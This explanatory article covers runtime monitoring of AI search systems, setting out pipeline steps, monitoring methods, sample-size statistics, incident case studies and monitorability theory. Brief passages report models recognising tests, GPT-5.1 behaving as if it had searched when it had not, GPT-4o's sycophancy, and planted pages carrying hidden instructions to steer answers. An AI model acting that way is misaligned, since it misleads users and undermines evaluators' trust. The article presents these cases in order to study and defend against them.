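# Runtime monitoring of AI search systems

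## How AI search works and what monitoring it means

An AI search system is an online service that takes a question, looks up documents (mostly web pages) and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with links to the sources. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Examples of AI search systems include Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its ordinary results), Google's separate AI Mode, ChatGPT's web search and Perplexity. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) reports that more than a billion people use AI Overviews. Runtime monitoring of an AI search system means measuring its behaviour while it serves real users, to detect and respond to problems.

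An older search engine returns a ranked list of links and leaves the user to read, compare and draw conclusions. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2024) contrasts that list with a generated text that does all three for the user. A list can rank a bad page first, but a generated text can also merge two good pages into a false sentence. A list draws on a finite set of documents, so people can grade each document once and reuse the grades. A language model may produce a new text every time, so grades for earlier answers are a poor guide to the quality of new ones.

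### One question, step by step

The steps below trace an example query from Google's guide for website owners, "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", through a typical system. Products differ in their details, and operators publish only some of those details. Here, a release means a new version that the operator tests as a whole before putting it into service. Between releases, the web and the index of it, the model and its instructions, the users, and the people who plant content to try to steer answers all keep changing.

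The system first determines whether to write an answer. Google shows an AI Overview only when its systems find that one would add to the ordinary results, so Overviews "often don't trigger", according to Google's *AI features and your website*. Google also tries not to show them for "data voids", searches for which the web offers little good-quality content, and the 2025 version of AI Mode generally fell back on web links when confidence in the response was low. ChatGPT always replies, but it has to determine whether to search first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. These decisions can change for the lawn question even if the software stays the same. If a regulator bans a common weedkiller on Tuesday, a routine gardening query becomes a query about the news, for which Google's systems are more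 likely to show only links.

The model then rewrites the question as search queries. Google's "query fan-out" turns one question into several queries that run at the same time, such as "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". ChatGPT also rewrites questions, and it can use the user's approximate location and saved memories, so two people who type the same words may trigger different searches.

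Switching models can also change which pages a search returns, even when the web has not changed. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) counted the queries behind responses on the ChatGPT website. Across 491 responses, GPT-5.4 Thinking issued an average of 11.82 queries in 3.20 rounds of searching. The faster Instant versions mostly stopped after one round, and 5.5 Instant sent multiple queries more often than 5.3 Instant did. The Thinking model answered different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and the study does not establish that extra queries lead to better citations. Users' prompts change too. Search Engine Journal reported, from a podcast with Google's Nikola Todorovic, that longer prompts are driving new search traffic.

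The system then runs the rewritten queries against an index owned by either the operator or an outside search engine. Some suppliers also keep copies of pages. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that Tavily crawls web content once and serves its own copy for every later query. If a manufacturer then corrected the dose on its weedkiller page, an AI search system could keep using the old figure. Rankings also change. Google (2026) told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority that it continuously tweaks its algorithms and that not every tweak merits a blog post.

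The set of sources available to AI search can also change as sites opt out or people try to get pages included. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, describes a switch that lets a site stop its pages from being used for grounding, that is, as sources for AI answers. PPC Land reports that changes to this setting take one to two days to take effect. Google's spam policy forbids creating separate pages for every variation of a search, including fan-out queries, when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

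Whole pages are often too long to give to the language model, so the system splits them into passages and chooses among those. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research copy of such a pipeline, does this in two stages. The first, faster stage ranks passages by their own text and by structural information about their pages. It then merges the rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by summing 1/(k + rank) over all the rankings, where k is a constant. In the second stage, a slower model called a cross-encoder reads the query together with each passage and scores the pair. The top passages go to the language model. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) points out that reranking and limits on text length may remove candidates that retrieval had found. For example, a weedkiller page may give the dose in one passage and the advice to keep dogs off the lawn in another, and only the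 dose may reach the model. Because passages compete, a new page can also displace an old one that hasn't changed.

The model then writes the answer from the question, the passages and the operator's standing instructions. Gienapp and colleagues also describe the reverse order, in which the model writes first and the system then looks for sources that support the text. A small edit to the instructions, such as a demand for shorter answers, or a model update by an outside supplier can remove the safety warning from the lawn answer. A planted page may contain instructions meant for the model instead of the reader, such as to recommend one brand. Answers vary even when none of this happens. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an outside review of AI Overviews and AI Mode, found that both answered the same question differently from one search to the next.

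The system attaches links to statements in the answer. A statement may have no link, one or several, and OpenAI warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Even if a link is correct at first, the page's owner may later edit the text, so that a reader who follows the link finds something the model never used. To judge such an answer fairly, a monitor needs a copy of the passage stored when the system produced the answer.

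The last step is displaying the answer. For many queries involving health or money, AI Overviews add a notice about seeking expert advice or verifying the information. Most of the change at this step is in readers' behavior. People who once opened the sources may come to rely on the summary, and the same error would then do more harm.

Each step can leave a record that a monitor checks for signs of a problem. The signs in the right-hand column are invented examples for the lawn question and similar questions.

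| Step | What a monitor could record | A possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to answer | Answer or links only; the confidence score behind the choice | The share of gardening questions with an answer doubles overnight |
| Query rewriting | Queries, rounds of searching, model version | Queries about chemical-free methods disappear |
| Retrieval | Addresses of pages, age of each copy, failed fetches | A site unknown last month supplies a fifth of the pages |
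| Choice of passages | Passages kept and dropped, with scores | Safety warnings no longer reach the model |
| Writing | Full text, instructions in force, model version | Doses in answers exceed those in the passages |
| Citation | The passage behind each link | More statements carry no link |
| Display | Text and notices on screen, clicks, complaints | The notice about expert advice is missing |

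Only the operator holds most of these records. Someone outside the company sees the question, the answer on the screen and its links.

### What counts as runtime monitoring

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes monitoring as continuous observation of a system in production. Engineers add code to collect data, compute measures from the data and look for departures from expected behaviour, which can be defined by a rule, a source, a fact or the system's own past record. The work can be fully automatic or as manual as an engineer reading user complaints. Naveed and colleagues regard monitoring as an extension of testing. Testing before release uses questions that the testers pick and the web as it is that week, so it cannot cover later questions or changes to the web. Monitoring takes its cases from actual use.

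An A/B test also runs on live traffic, but its purpose is to choose between versions. Google says it shows a new feature to a small, randomly selected share of people and measures, for instance, whether they click on it and whether the page loads more slowly. It counts 16,871 live traffic experiments and 4,781 launches for 2023. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that Baidu used an A/B test to compare its AI search with its older web search, and separately had professional annotators compare the two. The annotators found no gain on simple queries and gains of 5% and 13% on harder ones.

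Results like these show which version does better at the time of the test, but they can miss problems that both versions share. If a planted page misleads both equally, the test shows no difference between them. A monitor that compares the service with its own record from last month might detect the problem.

In an outside audit, such as Common Sense Media's review, people independent of the operator ask the service their own questions and grade what it returns. Auditors have no stake in a good result, but they cannot see which passages the system dropped or what instructions the model received, and their findings cover only the days they searched. An audit that repeated the same questions every week would be close to monitoring.

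Runtime verification is an older software engineering practice with a similar name and a stricter method. It checks a running program against a formal property, such as that the program always confirms that a list has another item before reading it. Recording code reports events to a monitor, which returns a verdict that can trigger a fallback. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, by Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, applies this scheme to neural networks, the kind of program to which language models belong. The adapted method keeps the main advantage of runtime verification, which is that test cases come from real use and don't have to be invented. It is less exact, because engineers generally cannot define a neural network's failures precisely and have to measure surrogates, quantities that stand in for the property of interest. AI search has a few properties that can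 be defined exactly, such as that every link should lead to a page the system retrieved, but the correctness of an answer is not one of them.

### NIST's definition and its six categories

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines monitoring more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation". It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, potentially continuous, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. It covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, so it excludes adoption figures and economic trends.

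By this definition, AI Mode was already post-deployment in March 2025, when it was an opt-in experiment for some paying subscribers. A single outside audit of a live service would also count as monitoring, although nobody may be able to act on it while the service runs. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open.

From three workshops and 87 papers they derived six categories. The examples from AI search are added here:

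- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system continues to work as intended. An operator could track, week by week, the share of statements that the cited pages support.
- Operational monitoring concerns the infrastructure and the consistency of service. Page fetches that time out, so that the model writes from half its sources, belong here.
- Human factors monitoring covers the quality and transparency of the system's dealings with people, such as whether readers can tell which source backs which sentence.
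- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse, for instance retrieved pages with hidden instructions to the model.
- Compliance monitoring measures adherence to laws, standards and guidelines. Google introduced its opt-out switch under pressure from the British regulator, and a monitor could check whether a site that has withdrawn still turns up as a source three days later.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring deals with properties that have wide downstream effects. One such property is the degree to which millions of answers on a subject lean on the same handful of websites.

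The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a planted page that makes the lawn answer wrong is both a security problem and a functionality problem.

### Inline checks, sampled monitoring and probes

The timing of a check determines whether it can protect the person who asked. An inline check tests one answer before or while the user sees it. It might compare the weedkiller dose in the answer with the dose in the cited passage and, if they differ, replace the answer with a list of links. AI Mode also shows links instead of an answer when confidence is low, though Google's 2025 document does not explain how its systems determine that confidence. If the check runs before the answer appears, the user has to wait for it. If the service instead shows words as the model produces them, a slow check can only remove text that the user has already begun to read.

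In sampled monitoring, a person or another language model judges a selection of answers that users have already received. This is too late to help those users, but it gives the judge time to read the sources. The results provide an estimate of how well the whole service is doing, and they protect later users if the operator acts on them. Google's external raters do related work for search as a whole. They measure the quality of search results on an ongoing basis, according to Google's submission to the British regulator.

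A probe is a fixed test question that the operator or an outsider sends to the live system on a schedule. No user is waiting for the reply, so there is nothing to block, but a probe can expose a fault before any real user encounters it. Because the wording stays the same, a change in the answers cannot be due to a change in what people ask, as it could be with a sample. A single changed reply proves little because, as Common Sense Media observed, results vary from one search to the next, so each probe needs repeating. Probes also lack real users' locations and saved memories, and they cover only the topics that somebody thought to include.

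To compare these methods, suppose a hypothetical AI search service generates one million answers a day, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) could harm a reader who acts on them. One of these recommends ten times the proper dose of weedkiller for a lawn. At this rate, the service gives a potentially harmful answer about every 86 seconds. Inline checks would have to examine all one million answers to have a chance of stopping every harmful one. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain one harmful answer on average, and a set of 200 probes would reveal the wrong dose only if one of them asked about weedkiller. Checks that can block answers would also sometimes block harmless ones, which make up 999,000 of the million.

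## Why testing before release is not enough

Companies test AI search systems before release, sometimes at length. The argument for monitoring them afterwards as well has four premises:

1. The system that people use differs from the one that testers examined.
2. Tests cover too few questions to rule out rare harms.
3. Some failures appear only in use.
4. Monitoring can find failures early enough to matter.

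Someone could accept the first three premises and still conclude that companies should release less, or release later. Monitoring makes a risky service safer only if it detects problems, so the case for monitoring depends on the fourth premise, which has the weakest support.

### The live system differs from the tested one

The web, the index, the model's instructions and the questions all change after release, but tests can differ from real use even on the first day. Rao and colleagues note that tests before release mostly run in controlled environments, without the variety of real interactions, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled at least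 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The format was often enough to identify a test, for instance when the questions read like an exam.

In tests for misaligned conduct, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, however.

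The software used to run a pre-release test can affect its accuracy more than the choice of questions. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, a fault that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. To forecast how often GPT-5.4 would do this, they had it write the next reply in conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest forecast errors remained when the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations, so that the questions matched. They suspect that their test software generated replies differently from the live software, a problem they have since addressed. If the test and live software had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

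Rates of misbehaviour also changed after release. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted the standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. Testing before release misses later changes, whether the operator or users make them.

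Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that people adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model. Few studies examine how long a test result stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI systems that act in several steps, and placed only 14 mainly under validity over time, compared with 105 under behaviour.

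The first premise, that a live system can differ from the tested one, is well supported, but the difference could make the live system better or worse.

### Small tests miss rare harms

The invented service from the previous section gives a million answers a day. Suppose testers ask it 3,000 questions drawn at random from real use and find no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of finding none in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n questions with no harmful answers, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 3,000 questions the limit is 0.1%, or 1,000 harmful answers a day, and a service with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty.

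The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, warns that the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more common than they are. But a clean test cannot rule out the higher rate. Lowering the limit to ten harmful answers a day would take 300,000 clean answers, and lowering it to one would take three million, the service's entire output for three days.

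The same guide applies the rule to subgroups of patients, such as one age group or sex, and the rule also works for groups of questions on one topic. If 60 of the 3,000 questions are about medicines and none of the 60 answers is harmful, the rate of harmful answers about medicines could still be as high as 5%.

Another medical source, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked when a study reports zero events. If the graders of the 3,000 answers recognise only half of the harmful ones and flag none, the true rate could still be 0.2%, or 2,000 harmful answers a day.

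All of these figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of what users ask, which often isn't true. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail, so results from 3,000 such questions set no definite limit on the failure rate in use. The true rate could be lower than the rule suggests, because the questions were unusually hard, or higher, because the testers missed a topic that causes failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that red-teaming finds severe failures that random sampling would miss, but doesn't measure how probable they are.

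OpenAI keeps a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues used them to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common with a new model. Among the kinds whose frequency changed by at least half, predictions from the challenging prompts were right about the direction 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss, compared with 92% for predictions from replies to randomly sampled conversations.

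### Two failures that testing missed

Two companies have published accounts of faults that their tests missed. The older account concerns Google's AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, Google offered the feature from May 2023 as an opt-in experiment called Search Generative Experience, then launched it to users in the United States in May 2024. Within days, people were sharing faulty answers, most famously a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza.

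Google's *AI Overviews*, a May 30, 2024 post by Liz Reid, then head of Search, lists the testing done before release: red-teaming, evaluations with samples of typical queries, and tests on a proportion of search traffic. The post credits people on social media with pointing out the errors and mentions no internal alarm. One of its examples is the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked Google before screenshots of the answer spread. Few serious pages discuss the question, and the AI Overview linked to a satirical article that a geological software maker had republished on its website.

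A sample of typical queries would almost certainly have missed the question about rocks. A tester who liked asking silly questions might have found the fault before release, but the launch brought millions of people trying different queries. Google also saw nonsensical new searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and those would not have existed without the launch.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries and limits on satire and on advice from user-written content. It also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This figure covers harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, not plain inaccuracy, so it is not an error rate. It also counts unique queries rather than the people who saw each answer, and Google's post does not explain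 how the company looked for violations. Google said many of the shared screenshots were fake, including some about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. An operator therefore needs its own records to check the errors that the public reports.

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault appeared in general conversation rather than in search, but an AI search system can inherit such a fault whenever its operator replaces the model that writes the answers.

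Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran question sets on mathematics, coding and chat, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Results on the question sets were generally good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the tests tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Some of the experienced staff reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update.

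The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The A/B test looked at the same kind of ratings, so OpenAI was judging the model partly on a measure it had been trained to improve.

Testing could have caught this fault too. OpenAI was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. After the withdrawal, it began adding tests for sycophancy. The two cases are evidence that testers overlook failures that use then exposes. This is a weaker premise than "some failures appear only in use", but it is enough for the argument, because an operator cannot know in advance which test it forgot. Uses that nobody had planned for are better evidence for the original premise. OpenAI writes that people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal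 advice, something it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

### Whether monitoring finds failures in time

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is also the better documented example of a company catching a fault after release. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it on Friday. It monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI therefore recognized the fault about three days after the rollout began and fully fixed it after about five.

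Whether five days is early enough depends on the harm. On the invented service, 1,000 harmful answers a day would total 5,000 in that time. Flattery probably does most of its damage over many conversations, so stopping it within a week prevents much of the damage. But a reader who applies ten times the proper dose of weedkiller may kill the lawn the same afternoon, and only an inline check could have protected that reader.

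It is also unclear how much monitoring helped in these cases. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users quickly noticed the flattery, and OpenAI does not separate their complaints from its internal signals. People outside Google found its errors, as they did again in 2026 with answers about liver tests. A monitor that tracked the wrong measure could even have delayed the response. If OpenAI had watched only thumbs-up ratings that weekend, the update might have looked like a success, as it had in the A/B test.

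The rule of three applies to monitors too. If the invented service has a judge read 1,000 random answers a day, a day without a harmful answer rules out only rates above 0.3%. At the true rate of 0.1%, about 37% of days would have no harmful answers in the sample by chance. A month without a harmful answer in 30,000 would lower the limit to 0.01%. But combining the days assumes that the rate stayed the same, and the monitor is meant to detect changes in the rate. Monitoring has the advantage over testing that it samples answers from current use.

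Rao and colleagues also found in their workshops that correct answers for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, so replies would come mainly from unhappy users. They also saw a need for thresholds that would trigger a review or correction, and one said the plan for responding to an anomaly was unclear. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues doubt that complaints and serious incidents alone are enough to monitor AI in health.

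The fourth premise therefore holds for only some monitors. It requires a measure that responds to the fault in question, enough answers to tell a change from chance, and an operator who acts on the result. Whether it holds also depends largely on how accurately the judges grade answers, which varies.

### Would larger and repeated tests do?

Critics could reply that the failures above came from small or badly chosen tests, and that better tests would make monitoring unnecessary. Williams and colleagues developed about the best available test of this kind. They took about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of ChatGPT models, picked user messages at random, removed everything after each one, and had the new model write the next reply. Because the conversations were a sample of real use, the share of bad replies was a direct forecast of the rate after release. Most forecasts were within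 a factor of two to five of the real rate, and an audit of the simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released.

For GPT-5.4, however, simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better for most categories whose rates changed substantially. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90%, yet the invented service would produce that failure every ten days on average.

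In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast risks at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. They estimated the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, which let the researchers extrapolate to larger volumes.

Eshra and colleagues work in stages instead. They start with random prompts, keep the fraction with the most severe replies, generate variations whose replies are at least as severe, and repeat. Multiplying the fractions gives the probability that a reply crosses a chosen severity threshold. For example, if three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and a fifth of the final prompts produce replies that cross the threshold, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%. They could estimate how often models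 produce extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from a mathematical distribution over fragments of text, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

These methods reduce the problem of sample size, but they do not supply questions that users have yet to ask or pages that nobody has written yet. OpenAI's method also depends on the live service, first for the conversations and later for the measurements that check the forecast. An operator that repeats a test on the live system every day is already monitoring it, since each question in the test is a probe.

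### Does monitoring excuse early release?

Another worry is that a company with a monitor will release sooner and let the public find the faults. Google's remark that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature" can be read as an admission that it does this. Search users did not volunteer to be testers, and they may not notice when an experiment becomes the standard product.

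Medicine has faced the same problem for longer. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how drug developers must test in stages before they give a drug to many patients, and how reporting of side effects continues after approval. Developers can hardly anticipate side effects that come from unapproved uses or from groups that the trials barely included. Reports to VAERS, the American database of adverse events after vaccination, helped reveal heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination. The finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Reports can also improve later testing. Race-related failures reported to MAUDE, a similar database for medical devices, informed new guidelines on whom to include in trials.

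Weidinger and colleagues argue that finding a risk before release allows more thorough and cheaper remedies, so they do not present the limits of testing as a reason to do less of it. If a developer catches a wrong dose in testing, they can correct the system before anyone reads the answer. After release, the operator also has to deal with the people who have already read it.

A drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it widely, but Google and OpenAI each decided for themselves that their tests were sufficient. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and to consider an opt-in trial phase for some updates. The objection supports commitments of that kind, but it is a poor argument against monitoring, because without a monitor the public would face the same faults for longer. It would be stronger if companies with good monitors released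 earlier, but neither company's post gives evidence on that.

### Can a monitor see the harm itself?

A monitor can record that an answer gave ten times the proper dose of weedkiller, but not whether the reader noticed the error, asked a neighbour or used that dose. A doctor who reports to VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, may know about both the vaccination and the illness. But a doctor treating someone who followed bad advice may never learn that it came from an AI search system, and the system's operator may never learn about the patient. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would like monitoring to cover health outcomes eventually, but they expect privacy rules and data held in separate organisations to make this difficult.

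Even where reports exist, they are a poor basis for calculating rates. Regulators advise against using the number of spontaneous reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs, according to the guide to drug safety evidence. Complaints about AI answers have the same weakness, since nobody knows how many people saw a harmful answer and did not report it. Some harms may not show up in any single report. Rao and colleagues cite the problem of harm spread across thousands of people, none of whom could detect it individually.

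Whether it is enough to monitor answers without tracking their outcomes depends on the type of fault. An answer that recommends ten times the correct dose of a lawn product is dangerous whether or not anyone follows it, so counting such answers is useful even without data on damaged lawns. Other answers are harmful only because of what a particular reader does next. An accurate list of harmless causes of chest pain could persuade someone who needs an ambulance to stay at home, and a monitor that checks each statement against its source would not flag it.

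## What counts as expected behaviour

The standard a designer chooses determines whether a monitor flags an accurate but dangerous answer, such as the list of harmless causes of chest pain. Open questions rarely have one right answer that a monitor could look up. For example, many different replies would help someone whose lawn is full of weeds. Gienapp and colleagues point to questions such as "Should I get life insurance?", for which hardly any single document contains all the information needed. For most answers, the designer therefore needs a standard other than a stored correct answer.

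### Five standards

A fixed rule is a requirement the operator sets in advance, for example that every cited link opens, or that the system doesn't answer questions on a barred topic. Software can test the links in every answer before the user sees it. A ban on a topic is harder to enforce because the software first has to recognise the topic. If the operator bars answers about doses of children's medicines, a user may name the medicine in one question and ask only "and for a two-year-old?" in the next, which doesn't reveal the topic on its own. Rules also cover only the problems someone foresaw, and a nonsensical answer can obey all of them.

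Agreement with the cited source means that the pages linked to a statement support it. Gienapp and colleagues treat any continuous stretch of text as a statement, from a phrase to a long paragraph. A judge (a language model that grades another system's answers) can compare each statement with the cited passage while the service runs, if the operator stored that passage. The comparison requires understanding the passage, but no other knowledge of the subject. The designer still has to decide what happens when one cited page supports a statement and another contradicts it, and whether a statement with no link counts as a failure.

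Most users probably expect answers to be true, but truth is easy to check only when someone already knows the answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA allows such checks in a test, because it contains just over 4,000 factual questions with stored answers. The AI company Oumi used it to check Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times. Oumi's accuracy figure covers only the answer to each question, not the other claims in the Overview. Google objected that some of the stored answers are wrong and that the questions are unlike those of real users. For live questions, a monitor can look up some facts, such as the approved dose of a weedkiller, in a trusted register. It can check others only after an event has happened, and many need an expert.

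A monitor can use a system's past behaviour as the standard, so no one has to define a good answer. For example, it can compute the average number of links per answer every hour and compare it with last month's figure. This takes little computation, even across all traffic. But a new service has no past behaviour to compare with, and a mistake that an old service has always made will count as expected.

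Suitability for the person asking is the hardest standard to check at runtime. The same dose table may suit a nurse but endanger a frightened parent, and the system usually has only the question, and perhaps a location and some saved memories, to tell them apart. A judge can guess who is asking, and complaints can later show that the guess was wrong. Operators can turn parts of this standard into rules, such as requiring every answer about chest pain to begin with when to call an ambulance.

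### What a finite record can settle

Watching a system cannot show whether it meets some standards, however good the judge is. Runtime verification theory identifies these standards. It treats the service as an endless sequence of events, of which the monitor has seen only the beginning. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a monitor with three verdicts: true, false and unknown. The monitor returns true or false only if no later event could change that verdict.

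Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, define a safety property as one that a finite record can refute. Such a property requires that something bad never happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the bad thing need not be dangerous. One example is "no answer ever links to a page that the system did not retrieve". A single answer with such a link makes the property permanently false. While none has appeared, the verdict stays unknown, because the next answer might contain one.

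A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, such as "every correction to a cited page eventually reaches the answers". No finite record can refute it. Suppose a manufacturer corrects the dose on its weedkiller page on Monday and the system still gives the old dose on Friday. The property has not failed, because the correction could still arrive on Saturday. No record can confirm the property either, since publishers will make more corrections. Amjad and colleagues prove that the general form, "every request is eventually acknowledged", can be neither confirmed nor refuted. A monitor for it would always return "unknown", because after any finite record every request might still be acknowledged, or some request might never be.

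Some liveness properties can be partly monitored. For example, a record can confirm that "the system will at some point cite the corrected page", but can never refute it. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) says that, in general, safety is easy to monitor and liveness is not. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) shows that published definitions differ on which properties a monitor can handle, and that some frequently cited definitions contain serious errors.

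In practice, an operator can solve this by setting a deadline. "Every correction appears in the system's answers within seven days" is a safety property, because a single correction still missing on the eighth day violates it.

Error rates need similar treatment. No finite record can disprove "in the long run, at most one answer in ten is wrong", because enough correct answers later could make up for any number of wrong ones now. The operator can instead set a limit on a fixed sample, such as no more than 130 wrong answers among 1,000 that a judge reads each day. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, the sample will exceed that limit by chance on about one day in a thousand.

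The theory also assumes that a monitor detects the bad event when it happens. "Every answer is true" is a safety property, since a single false answer violates it. But a monitor that cannot distinguish false answers from true ones will never report a violation.

### Deviation, fault and harm

Deviations, faults and harm can each occur without the others. A deviation is a measurable departure from expected behaviour. A fault is a defect in the system that can cause a deviation, such as an index that has stopped updating. Harm is a bad outcome for people, such as a ruined lawn or a late call for an ambulance.

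Bollig treats a fault as an event inside the system that an observer can only infer. In one of his examples, the output after the fault looks exactly like normal output, so no observer can detect the fault. In another, the output always changes eventually, but there is no limit on how long that takes. If an update to an AI search system disables the filter that keeps satirical pages out of answers, the answers look normal until someone asks a question for which a satirical page ranks well. That may happen within a minute or months later.

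A deviation can also be harmless. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* that AI Overviews drew on an average of 10.38 sources for searches on mobile phones and 9.42 on desktop computers. If phones made up half of all searches on weekdays and 80% on a public holiday, the overall average would rise from 9.90 to 10.19 on the holiday. A monitor tracking that average might raise an alarm even though the system's behaviour on each type of device had not changed.

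The opposite case, harm without deviation, is more serious. Suppose a system normally gets one answer in ten wrong, roughly the rate Oumi found for AI Overviews on SimpleQA in early 2026. The invented service, with a million answers a day, would then give 100,000 wrong ones. Even if only one in a hundred of those could hurt a reader, that is 1,000 potentially harmful answers a day. Comparing the error rate with past rates would not detect this problem if the rate stayed constant, but it would raise an alarm if the rate improved to 5%. To detect a constant high rate, the operator needs an absolute limit on errors and a way to judge whether answers are true.

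In *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, Sims applies the one-in-ten error rate to Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year and gets more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces an Overview, while Grossman and colleagues saw one for 51.5% of representative queries. Even half that number would be very large, and none of those errors would count as a deviation from the past record.

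### Five hard cases

The table shows how a monitor that used only one standard would treat five difficult cases. The fixed rules are the two above, which require that links open and that barred topics get no answer.

| Case | Fixed rule | Cited source | Truth | Past record | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking news: a winner named before the fight | Passes, unless the topic is barred | Passes if one supporting page is enough | Flags | Little or nothing to compare | Flags |
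| Faithful summary of a planted page | Passes | Passes | Flags, if the judge has independent evidence | Little or nothing to compare | Depends on the subject |
| Correct answer with an unsupportive citation | Passes | Flags | Passes | Passes if such answers are usual | Flags for a reader who needs to check |
| Conspiracy claim presented as one side of a debate | Passes, unless the topic is barred | Usually passes | May pass sentence by sentence | Passes if the system has always done so | Flags |
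| Different answers to the same question | Passes | Passes if each fits its own sources | Flags only contradictions | Passes within normal variation | Usually passes |

Breaking news is difficult because the facts change by the hour and few reliable pages exist yet. Grossman and colleagues took 863 trending topics from Google Trends in December 2025 and found AI Overviews for only 8.1% of the queries. The share was 4.8% for queries that had begun trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones. They suggest that Google may be withholding answers on purpose, in which case the low share would result from a fixed rule.

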